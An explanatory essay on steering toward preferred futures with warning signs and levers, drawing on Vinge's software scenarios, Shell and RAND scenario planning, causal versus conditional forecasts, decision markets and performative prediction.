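# Using early warning signs to steer toward preferred futures and away from dangerous ones

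## What the strategy is and where it came from

Steering toward preferred futures is a way of planning under uncertainty. Planners describe several ways the future could go, identify which are unwanted, watch for early signs of each, and act to make the better ones more likely. Because the aim is to change what happens, they can succeed without knowing in advance which future was coming. The people who shaped the method were thinking about nuclear war, oil supply and the future of computing.

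A *scenario* is a coherent account of one way the future could go, while a *forecast* states how probable an outcome is. "There is a 70% chance that oil will cost more next year" is a forecast. A story in which the Gulf states cap production, prices jump and importing countries ration fuel is a scenario, and someone can tell it without thinking it likely.

A *warning sign* is an observable event or measurement that is more likely if a given scenario is under way than if it is not. For example, oil ministers' complaints about low prices are not a warning sign of a production cut if the ministers complain just as often when no cut is coming.

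A *lever* is an action that can change which future happens, such as funding, regulation, delay or early access to a technology. *Steering* is using levers to change how likely different futures are. *Leaning* is steering gradually, by shifting effort toward developments that favour the preferred futures and away from those that favour the unwanted ones. For example, a government leans when it moves a tenth of its energy research budget from one technology to another. Outlawing a technology also uses a lever, but it is too abrupt to count as leaning.

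### Vinge's statement of the strategy

Vernor Vinge was a mathematician and computer scientist at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer. He is best known for the "technological singularity", the idea that technology will produce greater-than-human intelligence and that nobody can say much beforehand about what follows. In April 2005 he gave a talk about where software might be in twenty years at the technical conference of USENIX, an association for computing professionals, in Anaheim, California.

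Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, outlined the strategy in a few lines of slide notes under the heading "Defending against Futurology Foolishness". He advised against accepting any trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", or any single grand projection, and recommended working out a variety of credible scenarios instead. The uses he listed for them were watching for symptoms (his word for warning signs), taking advantage of opportunities and "Maybe, preventing the future". The rest of the talk applied this approach to four scenarios, ranging from a collapse of all computing to the singularity.

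The "maybe" was probably deliberate, because Vinge is similarly hesitant in his abstract *Possible Futures for Software* (2005), where he writes that attention to each scenario's "onset symptoms" could help in "adapting to (or affecting) what really happens". Both times he puts adaptation first and mentions influence only tentatively. Steering makes influence the main purpose, so his reasons for being tentative matter.

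In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that people can influence how superhuman intelligence arrives. If it is possible at all, they cannot stop it, because whoever forbids an advance in automation ensures that a competitor gets it first. But they still have "the freedom to establish initial conditions", just as small things set off even the largest avalanches. He was less sure that people would know which nudge was the right one, which may also be unclear with avalanches. Decades later he still believed people had this influence, telling an interviewer for Roland Berger's *Should we fear AI and singularity?* (2018) that "we can influence the initial conditions".

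Vinge expressed the second half most strongly in a 2008 interview, later published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024). He was reluctant to talk about planning because nobody can picture the causes and effects that determine what is dangerous and when. He expected that ignorance to lead some people to do nothing and others to become fanatical about suppression. This worry is more serious than ordinary uncertainty about what will happen, because a planner can have an excellent list of futures, recognize early which one is unfolding, and still steer the wrong way.

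In the USENIX slides, Vinge also admits that "this approach does not cover the space of all surprises!" He hoped only that several scenarios would leave more flexibility than "betting the farm on one vision of the future". That modest, comparative claim is hard to argue with. But the approach can still miss a future that nobody has written a scenario for, because nobody has worked out its symptoms or is watching for them.

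As a partial remedy, Vinge advised scenario planners in Lightspeed's interview *Vernor Vinge* to write a scenario in which the future they expect doesn't happen, and to give a plausible explanation why. He had done this himself in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), a lecture on futures without the event he considered the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. The exercise adds futures to the list, but only those the writer can imagine.

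A longer list of scenarios would also not help with a future that arrives without useful warning. A few months after the USENIX talk, Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, described a "hard takeoff", a transition to superhuman intelligence that might take less than 100 hours and come "without obvious precursors". People watching for this scenario might still see no useful sign of it, so anyone who wants to make it less likely has to act before any sign appears.

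### Scenario planning at RAND and Shell

Vinge's one example of scenario-based planning on the USENIX slide was the future of oil prices and the founders of GBN. GBN, or Global Business Network, is a consulting company that Peter Schwartz helped found after working on scenarios at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. Shell's planners had borrowed from the American nuclear strategists of the 1950s.

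The US Air Force set up RAND, a think tank, after the Second World War. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Has Futurism Failed?*, the weapons then under consideration would take so long to develop that planners needed new ways to judge what an enemy might be capable of decades later. Herman Kahn, an early member of RAND's staff, responded with plausible stories about how a war with hydrogen bombs might start and unfold. He published *On Thermonuclear War* in 1960 and had left RAND by 1962 to co-found the Hudson Institute, according to INFORMS's *Herman Kahn at RAND*. Leo Rosten, a humourist and screenwriter who also worked for RAND, gave his colleagues the name "scenarios" for these stories, a slightly outdated Hollywood term for the outline of a proposed film, according to Mechanical Dolphin's *Scenarios, cinema, and the horizon of dreams* (2024).

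Companies began using the technique in their planning in the late 1960s. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) traces this history through company archives. Shell is the best-known case, and its planner Pierre Wack wrote a detailed account of the failures that came before its first successes.

In 1965 Shell introduced a planning system that looked six years ahead, the first year in detail and the next five in outline. Wack (1985) recalled in *Scenarios* that managers had unconsciously designed it for a world of "more of the same". An internal study looking ahead to the year 2000 then concluded that the oil industry could not keep expanding as it had, and that the market would switch from favouring buyers to favouring sellers. Shell asked a dozen of its largest companies and business sectors to look 15 years ahead. Wack, then at Shell's French company, knew Kahn's work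 and tried it on two open questions: whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce, and whether France would liberalise its oil market or keep it closed. Combining the two possible answers to each question gave four scenarios.

These scenarios were not much help, because combining obvious uncertainties produced obvious strategies that contradicted one another. The same thing happened on a larger scale when Wack's team presented four worldwide scenarios to Shell's top management. The set was internally consistent and covered a wide range of possible futures, but the managers could do nothing with it. They were used to uncertainty, since they regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on an exploration project. But in drilling they could reason from geological theory and comparable sites, whereas the scenarios gave them only the raw uncertainty, with no basis for judgement.

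A distinction between uncertain and predetermined elements rescued the exercise. Predetermined elements are events that have already occurred, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. Wack's example was monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Once it has fallen, anyone who knows the river knows that something extraordinary will happen within two days at Rishikesh, three or four days after that at Allahabad, and two days later at Benares. His team looked for predetermined elements in oil and found that Iran's reserves would shrink quickly relative to its production in all their scenarios. They concluded that Iran would come to prefer higher prices to higher output, which largely settled a question that had looked open.

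The distinction between what is already determined and what is still open also applies to steering, because levers can only change what is still open. A planner who hasn't separated the two may spend a great deal of effort trying to change what is already determined. Once rain has fallen upstream, for example, the towns downstream can only prepare for it.

In October 1973 Arab producers began an oil embargo, and prices soared. The introduction to Wack's article credits Shell's management with being ready for "the eventuality—if not the timing" of the crisis. In a history of its scenario work, Shell (2013) likewise describes its decision makers as "mentally prepared". An article in strategy+business goes much further, crediting scenario planning with warning Shell's directors of the 1973 crisis, the 1979 price shock, the 1986 oil market collapse and the fall of the Soviet Union.

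The historian Jenny Andersson, who worked in the scenario archives, writes in *Ghost in a Shell* (2020) of "considerable hyperbole" in the management literature that followed Wack's articles, and of a "mythologization" that Schwartz continued at GBN. Some of the story is accurate. Senior executives received the first oil-price scenarios by mid-1971, according to Harvard Business Review (2013), so they had two years to consider the subject before the embargo. The separate claim that the scenarios improved Shell's decisions comes mostly from the company, its former planners and their admirers.

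Andersson argues that Shell also used its scenarios to influence the world it operated in, a use that Wack's account leaves in the background. OPEC, the producers' cartel, and the Club of Rome, a group that warned of limits to growth, were both presenting oil as a limited resource. In Andersson's account, Shell used the scenarios to promote a different view, that innovation would carry the oil market past such limits. If she is right, Shell was partly steering toward a future that suited it, as well as adapting to change.

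### Putting technologies in a safer order

The strategy takes its list of possible futures, and the habit of watching for early signs of them, from scenario planning. Scenario planning offers less guidance on what an outsider should do about a technology that nobody can stop. For that, the strategy draws on a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about threats to human survival. Bostrom proposed *differential technological development*, which means changing the order in which technologies arrive so that protective ones come before the dangerous ones they guard against.

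Vinge reasoned in a similar way in the September 2005 talk. He found the arguments that research bans are futile very good, so he asked which route to superhuman intelligence deserved encouragement. He chose intelligence amplification, the use of computers to extend human minds, because it might let people keep up with events as the transition approached. He conceded that this might not slow the transition at all. He also reported an objection from a friend, Mike Gannis, that humans carry the baggage of millions of years of bloody evolution, while machines designed from scratch could be much less destructive. Vinge called the objection valid and replied that open research and a large number of beneficiaries would reduce the danger. His proposal is leaning without any prohibition, and it faces his earlier difficulty of knowing the right nudge.

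### Three things it resembles

The practice most similar to this strategy is forecasting. Wack thought forecasts were dangerous because they are often reasonably accurate, working while the world stays the same but failing at the major shifts. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%. Wack stopped looking for better forecasts and built the uncertainty into his reasoning instead. Steering also has a different aim from forecasting. Someone who sees a 30% chance of a disaster and acts to reduce it to 10% wants to prevent the disaster, and has no stake in whether the 30% was well judged. Forecasts can still be useful inputs to steering. Vinge kept making them, and on the USENIX slides he called the singularity the most likely of the futures that were not disasters.

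Preparing for whatever comes is also different from steering. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening and would cost $100 billion, an expected loss of $20 billion. If steering halved the chance, or preparation halved the damage, the expected loss would fall to $10 billion. But steering requires knowing what makes the event more or less likely. Preparation can work without that knowledge, and sometimes without knowing which event is coming. In the 2007 lecture, Vinge recommended self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, which would improve humanity's chances whether the disaster was a nuclear war or something nobody had thought of. Preparation is therefore a natural way to guard against surprises that scenarios miss. Shell's readiness in 1973 was also preparation, because imagining an oil crisis did not make one less likely.

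A fixed plan can be just as ambitious about changing the world as steering is. A ministry that resolves to build forty reactors in twenty years means to alter the future, but its plan includes no way to find out whether the future is turning out differently from what the ministry assumed. Shell's six-year system had the same defect. Someone who steers may also commit to actions well in advance, but ties them to signs, so that different observations lead to different actions.

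### The order of work

The user first chooses which questions to ask, because changing an outcome requires different knowledge from predicting it. They then develop scenarios and decide which are unwanted, and for whom. For each scenario, they identify signs that would appear early and would be less common if a different future were under way. They decide how strong a sign must be to justify action and how long it is safe to wait, and settle in advance what each sign will trigger. Then they choose what to speed up and what to slow down. Finally, they judge the result, which is hard because a disaster that was prevented looks much the same as one that was never coming.

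Few users will finish this in one pass. Wack found it almost impossible to go directly to scenarios that managers could act on, and he came to use the first set to learn what to ask in the second.

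## Why steering needs different questions from forecasting

A forecaster asks how probable an outcome is:

P(outcome)

Someone who is steering asks how much an action would change that probability:

P(outcome | do(action)) − P(outcome | do(nothing))

The vertical bar means "given that". If the second expression equals −0.06, the action makes the outcome six percentage points less likely. If it equals zero, the action is useless for steering, no matter how likely the outcome is.

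The "do" comes from causal modelling, in which researchers draw arrows from causes to their effects. It separates making something happen from seeing that it has happened. A low barometer reading is good evidence of a coming storm, so P(storm | low reading) is high. Pushing the needle down with a finger doesn't affect the weather, so P(storm | do(low reading)) is just the ordinary chance of a storm. On the diagram, "do" erases every arrow that points into the thing someone is setting. In this example, it erases the arrow from air pressure to the reading, because air pressure no longer moves the needle once a finger is holding it. *Supplement to Causal Models* (Hitchcock, 2018) uses diagrams with such arrows removed to state the rules for calculating with "do".

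Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, contrast a rain dance with an umbrella. A policymaker considering a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain. Someone considering an umbrella needs only the chance of rain, because carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather. They write the payoff as π, the action as X₀ and the outcome as Y, and split the effect of the action on the payoff into two parts:

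dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂X₀)

The first part is what the action gains if the outcome, Y, stays the same, and estimating it requires predicting Y. The second is what the action gains by changing Y, and estimating that requires knowledge of causes. Preparation is like carrying an umbrella, which has only the first part, while steering is like a rain dance, which has only the second, if it works.

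### An example with numbers

Gene-synthesis machines make DNA to order. Some sequences could help someone build a dangerous virus, so a supplier can screen each order against a list of those sequences. In this invented example, the unwanted future is one where the machines spread before screening does, and thousands of laboratories can make any sequence without being checked.

Suppose this future has a probability of 20% and would do 100 units of harm. A government could pay 4 units to develop screening and build it into the machines, which would cut the probability to 14%. The forecaster's answer is 20%, while the answer for steering is the change in probability from screening, 0.14 − 0.20 = −0.06. Expected harm would fall from 20 units to 14, so the government would prevent 6 units of expected harm at a cost of 4, for a net benefit of 2 units.

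Suppose a second future would do the same harm and has a probability of 60%, but nobody can prevent it. Its expected harm is 60 units, three times that of the 20% future. It still deserves less preventive effort, because spending 4 units on prevention would achieve nothing, but it may be worth preparing for. If spending 10 units on medical stockpiles would halve the damage, it would reduce the expected harm by 30 units.

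Ranking dangers by probability, or even by probability times harm, would therefore direct prevention money to the wrong dangers. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) see this as one reason decision makers underuse forecasts, since they can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether an action would change that probability.

### When a conditional forecast misleads

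The 14% is the difficult number to get. A conditional forecast estimates how likely the bad future is if the government adopts the programme and how likely it is if the government doesn't. These estimates are of P(outcome | action), not P(outcome | do(action)), so the difference between them can have the wrong sign as a measure of the programme's effect.

To see how, split the example according to how fast the machines spread. The programme removes three-tenths of the risk in either case.

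| | Fast spread (25% of cases) | Slow spread (75% of cases) | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk without the programme | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| Risk with the programme | 35% | 7% | 14% |
| How often the government adopts it | 90% | 10% | 30% |

The trouble comes from the last row, which shows that the government mostly acts when it is already alarmed. Out of 1,000 possible cases, it adopts the programme in 225 with fast spread and 75 with slow spread. The bad future arrives in 84 of those 300 cases (28%), but in only 80 of the 700 cases without the programme (11%). Both conditional forecasts are accurate, but anyone who read the difference between them as the programme's effect would cancel it.

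A planner who knows that the speed of spread drives the decision can easily correct for it. They compare fast cases with fast cases and slow with slow, then weight the results by 25% and 75%, which recovers the 20% and the 14%. But in practice the government may have acted on information that no forecaster has. Past records can be just as misleading. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research on lending, where testing credit algorithms on approved applicants misrepresents their accuracy for all applicants.

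The blogger Dynomight gives a medical example in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But they are also thinner, richer and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest the vitamin itself reduces the risk of death only a little.

Conditional forecasts are the right tool for choosing warning signs, because a sign only has to be correlated with a scenario, not cause it. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, recommends asking experts how their forecast for a big question would change if they knew the answer to a smaller one. In one example, an expert raises a forecast from 10% to 13% after thinking through a related event. Molly scores the smaller questions by their mutual information with the big one, which measures how much knowing one answer reduces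 uncertainty about the other. This measure is the same in both directions, so umbrellas are as informative about rain as rain is about umbrellas. A high score can therefore identify a good warning sign, but it doesn't show whether changing that sign would change the outcome.

### Decision markets

The decision market is the most elaborate attempt to base decisions on conditional forecasts. The economist Robin Hanson first proposed it in April 1996, as he recalls in *My Best Idea* (Hanson, 2026). In an ordinary prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 40 cents suggests a probability of about 40%. A decision market runs a market for each option and refunds the bets on the options nobody chooses. A board thinking of firing its chief executive could compare the share price traders expect after a firing with the price they expect otherwise. Hanson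 calls government by this method "futarchy".

Dynomight objects that the prices reflect P(outcome | action). Suppose that firing the chief executive would slightly help the company, but traders have heard rumours that the chair wants to ruin the chief executive. A firing would suggest that the rumours are true and that the chair may go on to damage the company too. Traders therefore expect a lower share price if the chief executive is fired, even though the firing itself would raise it.

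Hanson accepts that this can happen and calls it decision selection bias. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he says it arises only when new information appears after traders set the prices but before somebody decides. He suggests letting the decision maker's insiders trade, announcing the moment of decision just beforehand, or letting the prices determine the decision directly.

Dynomight replies that putting the market in charge isn't enough, and uses two coins to show why. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails. The organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price, pays $1 for heads and refunds all bets on the other coin. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for coin B. If other traders discover that coin B always lands tails, its price collapses and the trader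 gets a refund. If they discover that it always lands heads, the trader collects $1.

Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction market site Manifold, ran this experiment with real traders and arranged to reveal the truth about coin B a day before the close. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, coin B rose to 90%. Dynomight conceded that by the close the prices were right, because by then everyone knew which kind of coin it was. So Dynomight designed a harder version, in which each day brings a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes at once and a 1 in 30 chance that the organiser reveals the truth. Either event is equally likely to come first, which makes the break-even price U of coin B before any news

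U = ½ × 0.59 + ½ × (0.59 + 0.41 × U)

or about 74 cents. If the market closes before the reveal, it picks the worse coin.

Hanson agrees that both versions produce badly biased prices, and he advises against setting markets up that way. If nobody knows when the decision will come, he would hold a separate market just before each possible moment, with "wait" as a third option. This answers the coin examples, but its usefulness for real policies depends on whether organisers can get all the relevant information into the prices before the decision. His critics are much less hopeful than he is that they can.

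*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that traders can create the bias without any outside news. Its example is a bailout that would help if a crisis were coming. When each trader knows only a little about the economy, the market's approval of a bailout suggests that the others are worried. Traders therefore expect bad times after approval, and the price counts against a policy that would help. The post acknowledges that the bias shrinks when everyone is well informed, but a decision market is most useful when information is scattered, so this doesn't help Hanson much. Real-world evidence is scarce. The post cites conditional markets at Ford that were badly calibrated, possibly because Ford cancelled some of them.

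#### Randomising the decision

If a coin toss decides whether to adopt a policy, adoption doesn't depend on the circumstances, so P(outcome | action) equals P(outcome | do(action)). Hanson, in *Decision Selection Bias*, describes a decision maker who rolls two dice, tosses a coin to choose the policy if both show one, and consults only the prices for that case. This would occasionally lead to adopting a policy that nobody wanted. He also suggests a version that avoids this, in which the system randomly rejects about 5% of the changes it would otherwise have accepted. That gives good estimates of what happens without a change, but the estimates of what happens with one could still be biased.

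Randomizing a few decisions does little good if the bets pay out on all decisions, random or not. Suppose a government adopts a policy in 90% of bad times, then starts deciding 5% of all cases by coin toss. It still adopts the policy in 88% of bad times, so adoption is nearly as strong a sign of trouble as before.

The traders' incentives are a separate problem. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) discusses how forecasters may gain by lying if the planner always chooses the option with the best forecast. Suppose the market gives option A a 50% chance of success and option B a 10% chance, while an expert knows the true figures are 55% and 50%. The expert earns money by correcting the forecast for whichever option the planner tries. Under a common scoring rule, the reward grows with the square of the correction, so correcting B by 40 points pays 64 times as much as correcting A by 5.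 The expert does best by raising B to 50% and lowering A to 49%, so that the planner tries B, the worse option.

Chen and colleagues proved in 2011 that a decision market of this kind rewards honesty if and only if every option has some chance of being chosen, a theorem that *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) restates. The organiser must also scale each payout by the inverse of that chance. A bet on an option with a 2% chance of being chosen pays 50 times as much, which exactly offsets how rarely it pays. The expert in the example then gains by correcting both forecasts.

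This repair works, but *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that the planner must sometimes choose an option that the forecasts rate as worse, and that small probabilities expose the organiser to very large losses. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) avoids random choice by making forecasters compete for a fixed total reward, and proves that this removes their incentive to sway the decision. In a simple simulation, this method improved both the forecasts and the decisions.

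The post on futarchy as a parasite claims that no payout structure can work. Its example is a market that pays out in only 1% of cases, while officials follow the prices about 80% of the time in the rest. A corrupt contractor could then afford to risk about 160 times the value of a contract on pushing up its own price, since it would rarely have to pay. But that calculation doesn't increase the payouts to make up for their rarity. If they were 100 times larger, the contractor could afford to bet only about 1.6 times the contract's value, and honest traders would have a much stronger reason to bet against it. Somebody would have to fund those bets, though, so a working payout structure seems difficult in practice but not impossible.

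Few governments will decide by coin toss whether to adopt a national screening programme. They can more easily randomise part of it, such as which laboratories receive subsidised screening first. A planner who is only interviewing experts can simply ask them to imagine that a coin toss had decided whether the government adopted the programme. This stops the experts from treating adoption as a sign that the times are dangerous.

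### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Publishing a forecast is an action that can change the outcome. In 1948 the sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. He described a sound bank that fails because its depositors hear that it is failing and rush to withdraw their money. The philosopher Karl Popper used a broader term, the "Oedipus effect", for any influence of a prediction on the predicted event, whether it helps cause the event or prevent it. In the myth, a prophecy that Oedipus will kill his father leads the father to abandon him as a baby. Oedipus therefore doesn't recognise his father when they meet, and kills him.

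Moore's Law is a more constructive case. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for another decade. In 1975 he changed the doubling period to two years. From the 1990s the semiconductor industry published roadmaps of the technical problems its members had to solve, and by when, to keep up the pace. Equipment makers and chip designers could then work toward the same dates, and each firm had reason to expect that its rivals would meet them. Nobody knows how much of the doubling came from this coordination, because there was no chip industry without a roadmap to compare against. But the case suggests that people trying to steer can use a forecast to help bring about what it predicts, if enough people plan around it.

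Financial models can have a similar effect. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) recounts research by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo on the Black-Scholes-Merton formula for pricing options, which "made itself true" by shaping how traders behaved. (This Merton is the sociologist's son.)

Other forecasts turn out wrong because of how people respond to them. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, imagine officials who impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%. In their simplified model, distancing always works and its absence always leads to many cases. No single probability is then a correct forecast, since 80% brings distancing and few cases, while 30% brings no distancing and many cases.

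Two conditional forecasts solve the problem, one of many cases without distancing and one of few cases with it. Both stay true whatever the officials do. They work here because the forecast affects cases only through the officials' decision, and nothing else influences both that decision and the number of cases. A similar method failed for the screening programme because the speed of spread influenced both. A planner can therefore safely act on a conditional forecast only after ruling out such a shared cause or adjusting for it.

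#### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a general mathematical framework for forecasts that affect their own outcomes. In one example, a bank judges a borrower likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. In ordinary statistics, a forecaster looks for the model that best fits a fixed set of facts, but here the facts depend on which model the bank uses. The bank therefore has to measure its model's average error on D(θ), the pattern of borrowers and defaults that results from using a model with settings θ.

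A natural response is to retrain the model repeatedly, each time on the data collected while the latest version was in use. A *stable point* is a model that retraining leaves unchanged, because it is already the best fit to the data its use produces.

Their worked example is a coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the forecast. In one version, the chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecaster who starts at 70% finds that the coin lands heads 74% of the time. Raising the forecast to 74% raises the true chance to 74.8%, and further adjustments converge on the stable point of 75%, where the forecast matches the true chance.

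The forecast with the smallest average error is about 83%, which is above the stable point. It is too high, because the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. But the exaggeration also makes heads more common and the coin easier to predict, so the average squared error is 0.183, against 0.188 at the stable point. A forecaster judged purely on accuracy therefore has a reason to push the world toward predictable outcomes, whether or not anybody wants them.

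Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the error measure is well behaved and the world doesn't react too strongly to small changes in the model, but can fail to converge otherwise. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) has since shown that common learning methods reach stability in a wider range of cases.

A stable model can also lead to bad results. The bank's model may be stable because it correctly predicts the defaults that the bank's own interest rates cause, and more data would only confirm it. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that forecasters can always find forecasts that agree with outcomes on average, however people react, if they can randomise. But such forecasts can be worthless. In the Covid example, a forecaster could toss a coin to choose between forecasts of 50% and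 51%. Officials would impose distancing half the time, and many cases would follow the other half of the time. The forecasts would look almost perfectly calibrated, but officials couldn't use them to tell what was coming on any occasion.

For steering, the Covid forecast that officials heed and thereby falsify is worth more than an accurate one that they ignore.

### What steering still needs from forecasters

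Steering still requires forecasting, because the steering formula is a difference between two probabilities and someone has to estimate both. The starting probability matters even when the planner knows how well an action works. For example, the screening programme removes three-tenths of the risk and costs 4 units. It saves 6 units if the risk is 20%, but only 3 if the risk is 10%, which isn't enough to justify the cost.

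Short-range forecasts can improve the decision further. Suppose a forecaster can tell in advance whether the machines will spread fast or slowly. If they spread fast, the programme cuts the risk from 50% to 35% and saves 15 units. If they spread slowly, it saves only 3. A government that always adopts the programme makes a net gain of 2 units on average. One that adopts it only when it expects fast spread makes a net gain of 11 units in a quarter of cases, or 2.75 on average. A perfect forecast of the speed is therefore worth 0.75 units, even though it contains no information about what the programme does.

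People also have less time to react to a short-term forecast, so their reactions are less likely to make it wrong. Boeken and colleagues note that some Covid-19 forecasters kept to short horizons for this reason, because they expected unknown policy changes to have little effect in that time.

Preparing for an outcome depends more on forecasts than steering does, and may require nothing else. Kleinberg and colleagues studied hip and knee replacements under Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. These operations are painful and take months to recover from, so a patient who dies within the year gains little. The researchers used earlier insurance claims to predict which patients would die between one and twelve months after surgery. They then simulated reassigning operations from the riskiest 10% of patients to eligible patients at ordinary risk. This would avoid 10,512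 futile operations and redirect $158 million a year, without anyone needing to know how to extend the riskiest patients' lives.

Unlike estimates of influence, forecasts can also be checked against what happens. Once the government adopts the screening programme, nobody will see what would have happened without it, so nobody can check the 20%. A planner can partly get around this by breaking the claimed effect into steps. If the programme is supposed to work by getting screening into new machines, forecasters can predict what share of next year's machines will have it, and a year later the planner can count how many do.

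## Writing the scenarios and saying which are unwanted

In the gene-synthesis example, the unwanted future was already written down. Planners usually have to write their own scenarios, and their method affects which futures they notice and how easily they can find signs and levers for each one.

### Three ways to build a set

The quickest method is to pick two major uncertainties, take two contrasting answers to each, and describe the four combinations, as Wack did with gas supplies and the French oil market. For gene synthesis, a planner might ask whether the machines will spread fast or slowly, and whether their makers will compete on price or on safety. Fast spread with price competition is the future the planner already fears. The method helps with the less obvious combinations, because it makes planners describe futures they may not have considered, such as a small industry selling shoddy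 machines. A group can do this in an afternoon, without a computer model or agreement on any probabilities.

The drawback is that this method leaves out almost everything else. Ten yes-or-no uncertainties have 1,024 combinations, and it keeps four. Someone who is steering should also keep their own decisions off the axes. If a government made "screening or no screening" one of its two questions, half of its scenarios would only describe its own decision.

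In backcasting, a method named in 1982 by the Canadian energy policy researcher John Robinson, the planner describes a future they want or fear and works backward to the present, asking at each step what must have happened just before. Suppose that in 2040 thousands of laboratories can make any DNA sequence unchecked. Cheap machines without screening must then have been on sale for some years. Manufacturers presumably left screening out because buyers didn't ask for it and no regulator required it. Earlier still, engineers were designing the first models and could have added screening cheaply. Each step gives the planner something to watch, such as whether new models include screening, and often something to do, such as making screening a condition of research grants.

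That makes backcasting well suited to steering, but one chain of steps covers only one route to the end state. Unchecked machines could also spread because hobbyists learn to disable the screening, and a planner who watches only manufacturers would miss that. So it helps to ask, for each step, whether the end state could come about without it. Intervening at a step that every route includes is much more useful than intervening at one that people can bypass.

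A third method, Robust Decision Making, starts from a plan. Analysts run a computer model of the plan under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, mark the runs in which the plan fails, and use statistics to find the conditions those runs share. They call this last step scenario discovery, and the shared conditions are the scenario. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how RAND used the method for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water in a fast-growing part of Southern California. The agency's 2005 plan was to increase groundwater use by 75% and recycled water use by 600%, and it did not account for climate change.

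RAND tested the plan in 200 cases. The agency counted a case as a failure if the total cost was at least 20% above its original best estimate, and the plan failed in 120 of them. The model had six uncertainties, and a combination of three of them caused the failures:

- precipitation fell by at least 10%
- the amount of rain soaking into the region's aquifers fell by at least 3%
- climate change affected imported water more than expected

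If any one of these was missing, the plan did reasonably well. Nobody could have found that scenario by crossing two uncertainties, and the agency can use it to decide what to measure. The 120 failures don't mean the plan has a 60% chance of failing, because the count depends on the range of assumptions the analysts used.

In another case, the answer depended on a single assumption. When Congress debated renewing a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance in 2007, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that it would cost taxpayers money. Both had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 assumptions over thousands of runs and found that the result depended most on the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. At almost any level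 of compensation above zero, the guarantee saved taxpayers money.

These are RAND's accounts of its own successes. The method also needs a model, and a water system is much easier to model than a war or a new technology. The method can find an overlooked combination of uncertainties, but not an uncertainty that nobody put in the model. Still, Lempert and colleagues fairly object that the choice of a small set of scenarios by hand can look arbitrary or biased. A planner facing an unfamiliar problem will probably have to start with one of the simpler methods anyway, and build a model later if there is enough to put in it.

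### Vinge's scenarios and their symptoms

Vinge (2005) built his scenarios from a single curve, the exponential growth of hardware performance. Such growth can collapse, level off or continue, and each possibility gave him a scenario. He then added a fourth scenario that did not correspond to any growth curve.

- **The Machines Stop.** Growth ends in collapse. Vinge doubted that software alone would cause this, as long as people used many different programs. He worried more about semiconductors, because they are everywhere and some are so alike that one cause, such as an electromagnetic pulse, could disable them together.
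- **Legacy Software Forever.** Growth levels off, because hardware makers run out of ideas or programmers can't manage the complexity.
- **The Technological Singularity.** Growth continues for long enough to produce humanity's successors. They might come from artificial intelligence, from computers that extend human minds, from the internet itself or from networks of tiny processors embedded in ordinary objects.
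- **Ubiquitous Law Enforcement.** Computing lets the authorities enforce the law everywhere. This needs only a few more years of better hardware, plus "spectacular (and malignant) improvements in software".

Vinge gave a proper list of symptoms only for Legacy Software Forever. It included bloated software with less and less payoff, enormous project failures, and a rule he called Murphy's counterpoint to Moore's Law. The rule is that the best software can do grows only with the logarithm of hardware performance, so a second tenfold improvement in hardware helps no more than the first did. For The Machines Stop, he instead suggested precautions, which may be all a planner can take against a sudden collapse. One was to encourage hobbyists who build things without semiconductors.

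In the 2007 lecture, Vinge developed the levelling-off story into the "Age of Failed Dreams", in which nobody works out how to write the software for a singularity. Its symptoms form a chain, starting with projects that try to exploit more powerful hardware and fail more and more spectacularly, some so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Large automation projects fail too, as when a bug in a fully automatic air traffic system brings a dozen aircraft to the same point in the sky. Customers stop wanting better hardware because nobody can use it properly. Manufacturers slow down, so Moore's Law fails without reaching any physical limit, and materials science research stagnates. Data storage and other simple, regular structures keep improving the longest. Strong AI never arrives, and most people are not surprised.

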